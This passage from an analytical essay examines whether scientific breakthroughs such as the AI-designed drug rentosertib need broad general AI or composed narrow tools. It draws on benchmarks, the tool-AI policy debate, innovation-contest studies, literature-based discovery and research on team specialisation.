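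The first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial took the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial is to include 320 patients at 47 centres in China, who will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Its main measure is the yearly loss of forced vital capacity, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if things go well.

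### One broad system or several narrow ones

Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, called the Phase 2a trial one of the first real-world tests of a "fully AI-driven" process. That process used several separate tools. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) lists PandaOmics for finding the target, Chemistry42 for designing the molecule and inClinico for predicting trial outcomes. People also chose the disease, the filters and the binding pocket, hired the laboratories, and persuaded hospitals and regulators to cooperate.

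Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*, write that most laboratories still use AI tools in isolation, while scientists carry results from one tool to the next, notice failures and decide what to do about them. They see this coordination as a bottleneck and propose a system of AI agents to take over much of it.

The development of rentosertib therefore looks a lot like Drexler's picture of bounded services that people combine, though the tools differed in breadth. Chemistry42 needed knowledge of chemistry and a protein structure, whereas PandaOmics drew on a large part of the biomedical literature and included language models among its methods. Choosing a target was the broadest task that Insilico gave to software, and the one whose success remains most in doubt. The whole project needed knowledge of biology, chemistry, medicine, business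 and law, but no single program had all of it, and probably no single person did either.

### Two direct comparisons

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised and general-purpose models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question combines text with laboratory evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the answer must follow from that evidence. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, and 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

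The specialised models were language models adapted for science, not tools like AlphaFold. They came from the Intern-S series, which can also interpret images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training. The general group included the strongest models from the richest companies, so the gap may reflect how much those companies spent more than how broad their models' knowledge was.

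The models averaged 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that span several. This fits the idea that combining subjects makes a problem harder, but the averages include both specialised and general-purpose models, so they don't show whether general-purpose models do better on questions that span disciplines. Prior knowledge could also mislead the models. About a fifth of a typical model's errors came from relying on a familiar pattern instead of what the image showed.

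Han and colleagues also let 11 of the models search the web and 10 of them run code. Looking up facts accounted for 48% of the corrections they traced to these tools and could classify. As with Fodor's distant facts, a model can look something up instead of knowing it beforehand.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They asked scientists to rate AI-generated research ideas based on the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 replied. The researchers then trained models to predict which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. They trained one model on ratings from all fields, and others on ratings from a single field each.

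In biology, the specialised model did better on all three measures. It judged novelty correctly 68.6% of the time, against 63.1% for the general model and 50% for guessing. In chemistry the general model did better on all three, leading by 59.1% to 47.6% on feasibility, and in medicine it did better on two. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since biology supplied 68% of the papers they drew on and chemistry only 3%. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the social science model slightly beat the general one on all three measures, even though social science supplied fewer papers than medicine (9% against 20%).

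These results suggest that knowledge of neighbouring fields can partly make up for missing data in a field, which is consistent with Ngo's remark about scarce data. But all the models started from the same general-purpose language model, Qwen3-14B, so even the "biology" model had already learned from text on many other subjects, and the experiment compares only the last stage of training. Judging whether an idea sounds promising is also much easier than finding a drug.

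### The dispute over tool AI

Whether narrow systems can produce cures matters for policy, because anyone who wants to stop or slow general AI has to say what the world would give up. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the world would give up little. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to encourage "tool AI" instead. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute and worked on the parity experiment with Michaud, made a similar case in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). He thinks controllable tools could deliver most of what excites people about AI, including medical progress, without the risk of losing control to a system smarter than its makers.

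Tegmark was partly replying to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just published. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He explicitly means a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would do nearly everything human biologists do, including designing experiments, directing people or robots to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. He reasons that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries that make many others possible, such as gene editing and cheap genome sequencing, and he expects that a much larger number of capable researchers would make such discoveries much more often.

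AlphaFold is the best argument for tool AI, but drug failures in Phase 2 trials are the strongest reason not to rely on tools like it. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. No such archive exists for which protein to block in a given disease, and each new answer takes a trial. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI has succeeded in science mainly where people had already defined the problem, the constraints and the measure of success. Someone still has to define these for the rest of biology, which seems to take broad knowledge.

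Bisht and colleagues' argument also counts against expecting a virtual biologist soon. Papers on experiments, like published proofs, leave out most of the failures, as well as much of the practical skill of laboratory work. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on previously unpublished failed reactions chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. The missing knowledge in that case was extremely narrow. A general-purpose system could acquire such knowledge by running its own experiments, as Amodei imagines, but a specialised one could learn from the same records.

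The two sides disagree less about knowledge than their slogans suggest. Aguirre objects to the combination of three properties, so a very knowledgeable general system could still count as a tool if it had little autonomy. Amodei doesn't show that the broad knowledge has to be in a system that directs the research. A team of biologists with a general-purpose assistant and specialised models would together have much the same knowledge as such a system.

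Specialised models might still work more slowly than a virtual biologist, and how much this matters depends on which stages of development take the most time. Designing rentosertib took about 18 months, but at least six years will pass between the start of its Phase 2a trial in 2023 and a possible approval in 2029 or 2030. A virtual biologist would have to wait for the same patients. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect would need a shorter trial. If so, most of the gain would come from choosing better targets, the step where there is so far the least evidence that specialised models succeed.

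## Human research: outsiders, specialists and teams

Until a few years ago, only people solved hard problems in science, and researchers have collected a good deal of data on who they were and what they knew. Narrowly stated problems are the most useful to study, because any breadth has to come from the people who attempt them.

### Problems that had defeated a company's own scientists

InnoCentive, which grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001, ran prize contests for research problems, most of which its client firms had tried and failed to solve. A firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote a two- or three-page statement of each problem with clear criteria for success, and anyone could send in a solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms. Prizes averaged about $30,000,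 and a typical problem attracted about 240 readers and 10 solutions. The firms judged the solutions without knowing who had written them, and declared 49 of the problems (29.5%) solved. Winning solutions arrived after 84 days on average, though some firms had worked on their problems for years.

Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). They got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. After adjusting for factors such as hours of work and familiarity with similar problems, each step away from the solver's field was associated with a 3.3% higher chance of winning. The standard error was 1.7%, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. When they left out people who had worked in teams, the effect was slightly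 smaller and no longer statistically significant.

This is much weaker than the popular version of the finding, in which outsiders solve what experts can't. The average entrant rated the problem's distance from their own field at 2.9, which is still inside the field's boundary. People also chose which problems to attempt, so a botanist with no ideas about a polymer problem would not appear in the data. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect success to fall at very large distances.

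The contests also started from a biased set of problems, because the firms' own experts had already solved the ones they could. Suppose a firm has 100 problems and every chemist can solve the same 80. An outside physicist can solve one in ten, whether or not chemists can. The firm's chemists solve their 80, and the firm posts the other 20. The physicist solves two of these and a chemist from another company solves none, even though the chemist can solve eight times as many of the original 100. So the contests can show that knowledge from outside a field is useful once the usual methods have failed, but not that outsiders are better at hard problems in general.

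The winners don't seem to have had especially broad knowledge either. Solvers who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, though this effect was also weak. Nearly three quarters of the winners based their solutions at least partly on ones that they or others had already developed. One firm could not work out the significance of a tissue change seen in a research programme, even after consulting toxicology specialists. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally work on such questions, saw that methods common in her field applied and used them to solve the problem.

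In an earlier paper on the contests, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) found that contests were more likely to succeed when they attracted specialised scientists with differing interests. One contest, for a food-safe way to deliver a substance using a polymer, had four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small farming business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin. Each used an approach that was ordinary in their own line of work. The crowd had broad knowledge, though each winner may have used only a narrow part of it.

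### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, suggested that fish oil might help. At the time there were about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and 1,000 on dietary fish oil, and the two groups did not cite each other.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later tool for such searches, describes how Swanson found the connection. He began with the articles on Raynaud's, a few of which reported that patients had unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red cells. He then looked for articles that discussed these properties of blood but didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. If A affects B and B matters for C, then A may affect C, even if nobody has written about A and C together.

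In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested fish oil against olive oil in 32 patients. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before cold stopped the blood flow in a finger rose from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson wrote a note on an early report of this trial, taking the result as support for his view that unconnected literatures can contain undiscovered knowledge.

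Swanson's hypothesis was sensible and had passed one small test, but later evidence was less encouraging. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled the trials of several treatments, including three of fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were old and of poor quality, so fish oil may still work, but by then nobody had shown convincingly that it does.

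Finding such hypotheses is also easier than knowing which ones to take seriously. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network from nearly 13 million medical records, linking any two terms that appeared in the same record. Almost every term was connected to almost every other through some third term. When Wren ranked the terms connected with Raynaud's by how many links they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined score, which gave less weight to very common terms, put it 1,512th. A computer can easily list that many candidates, but nobody could test a thousand of them in clinical trials. The theory of search measures the difficulty of finding a distant fact in bits, and here it is about ten bits.

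### A few unusual references

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues looked for uses of distant knowledge in 17.9 million papers by examining which journals each paper cited together. They shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, and compared how often each pair of journals appeared in the real and shuffled data. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, and with *Life Sciences* far less often.

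They then scored each paper on how conventional its typical pair of journals was and on whether at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| Typical pair of journals | With a tail of unusual pairs | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | 9.1% were hits | 5.8% were hits |
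| Less conventional than in most papers | 5.3% were hits | 2.1% were hits |

The most successful papers were very conventional overall, with a small unusual part. This pattern held across most fields and decades. It suggests that outside knowledge is most useful to people who already know a subject well, as with the crystallographer.

However, the study is better evidence about what makes science influential than about what makes hard problems solvable, because citations measure attention, and a paper can get plenty of that for solving an easy problem in a popular field. Pairs of journals are also a crude measure of the distance between fields. Even among pairs from different disciplines, only 40% were rarer than expected by chance, and a rare pair may come from two neighbouring specialties whose researchers seldom interact.

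Uzzi and colleagues also found that groups combine references in unusual ways more often than individuals do. About 36% of papers by one author had a tail of unusual pairs, compared with 50% of papers by three or more. The larger groups' papers were no less conventional overall. A plausible reason is that a second specialist brings a second set of familiar references.

### The burden of knowledge

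The economist Ben Jones, one of Uzzi's co-authors, had already argued that research increasingly has to work this way. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), he starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, each generation must either study for longer or learn a smaller share of it.

American patents from 1975 to 1999 show both responses. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often a lone inventor's next patent was in a different technical field. That rate fell by about 6% per decade, which indicates greater specialisation.

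Jones also compared different fields over the same period. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the ones those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. This is partly because Jones counted only people who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, though he found similar results with other age limits.

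He explains this with a model in which the knowledge an inventor might need in one area, such as drugs, lies around a circle. If the area has depth D and an inventor learns a share b of the circle, the inventor must learn b × D in total. An idea needs the whole circle, so a team needs at least 1/b members. People move between areas until every area pays equally well, which in the model leads them to study equally long whichever area they choose. If everyone learns 3 units, a toy inventor in an area of depth 6 covers half the circle and needs one partner, while a drug inventor in an area of depth 12 covers a quarter and needs three.

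Jones's model assumes that each idea needs the whole circle, so it can't show that inventions need broad knowledge. His data are some evidence that they do, but he accepts that each trend could have another cause. Teams, for example, may also grow because equipment gets more expensive or because it gets easier to work with people far away. His best argument is that people were studying for longer and still becoming more specialized, which is hard to explain unless there was more to learn. Bloom and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This could be because the burden of knowledge has grown or because the easy ideas have run out.

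The knowledge a hard task requires can also come from a few related fields. Jones's main example is the first microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its overall design but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin. All three were experts in electronics or computing.

### Who has to understand the whole

The contests seem to favour outsiders and the patents seem to favour specialists, but both results are consistent with the idea that a hard problem may require broad knowledge across a group whose members each know a narrow field. A laboratory could then need broad knowledge without any of its members needing it, unless the person who combines their work has to know every field involved.

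In the contests, nobody had to know which field the answer would come from. The firm with the toxicology problem had not expected a solution from crystallography. InnoCentive announced each problem to as many as 80,000 people, who each only had to judge whether it looked like something they could solve. The firm could then recognise a good answer of an unfamiliar kind because it had written down what the answer must achieve. Its scientists needed to understand their own problem very well, but not the fields a solution might come from.

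The contests also depended on knowledge of people and institutions, but solvers did not need it because InnoCentive's staff had it. The staff recruited scientists, helped set the prizes, protected both sides' ideas and asked each winner's employer to give up any claim to the solution.

Swanson joined two fields without being an expert in either, but he had to judge which connections made medical sense. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes how Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later automated part of the method. Their program ignored several thousand uninformative words that people had listed by hand, and could restrict the results to a category such as dietary factors. Experts still had to review what remained. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) also gave their program structured background knowledge when they recovered the fish oil connection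 semi-automatically in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*. In these cases, connecting the fields required a shallow knowledge of medicine as a whole, broader than what either group of specialists used but far less detailed.

Jones's model has no role for someone who brings specialists together, since it assumes that teams form at no cost and that anyone with an idea can find the right partners. In practice, partners can be hard to find. Before the AI proof, for example, nobody had brought together the experts who might have refuted the unit distance conjecture. Drexler's composed services likewise need a planner to combine them.

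The person who combines specialists' work can know less about it when each piece can be judged separately. Suppose two specialists each build one part of a device. If each part has its own test, like the steps in Solomonoff's training sequences, someone who knows only the two tests can manage the work. If a part works only with the right version of the other, someone who understands both can rule out most combinations without building them, but two specialists who can't explain their choices to each other can't do this. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that some of the 117 unsolved contest problems may have been like this, interacting with the rest of a larger project in ways the firms missed when they split them off.

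### When learning is cheap

Human specialists are narrow largely because a career is short. A general-purpose AI model takes an enormous amount of text and computing power to train, but its developers only have to train it once and can then run as many copies as they can afford. In Jones's model, each inventor covers more of the circle when learning is easier, and if it is easy enough, one inventor covers all of it and needs no partners. Jones considered faster ways of passing on knowledge as an escape from the burden, but expected human biology to limit them.

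How people divide up knowledge is a poor guide to how AI systems will divide it. Human specialisation doesn't show that narrow systems are the best way to solve hard problems, because people had no easy alternative to specialising. And when one broad model solves a problem, a group of narrow systems might also have solved it, if something could combine their results. The total knowledge a given solution requires should still be similar for people and AI systems, because it depends more on the problem and the method than on who is using the method.

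Choosing among distant facts also remains difficult when learning takes little effort. A model that has read every medical abstract has read about fish oil, but it still has to choose from Wren's list of more than a thousand candidates. When each test is a trial in patients, more reading will help only if it improves the model's choice of which candidates to try first.

Members of a crowd also make different assumptions, an advantage that copies of a model may lack. Every copy of a broad model has knowledge of both toxicology and crystallography, but if training has biased the model against an approach, every copy will start with the same bias. Developers can give the copies different instructions or reward them for trying unusual ideas, but it isn't clear how much of the variety among 80,000 people with different careers this can replace.
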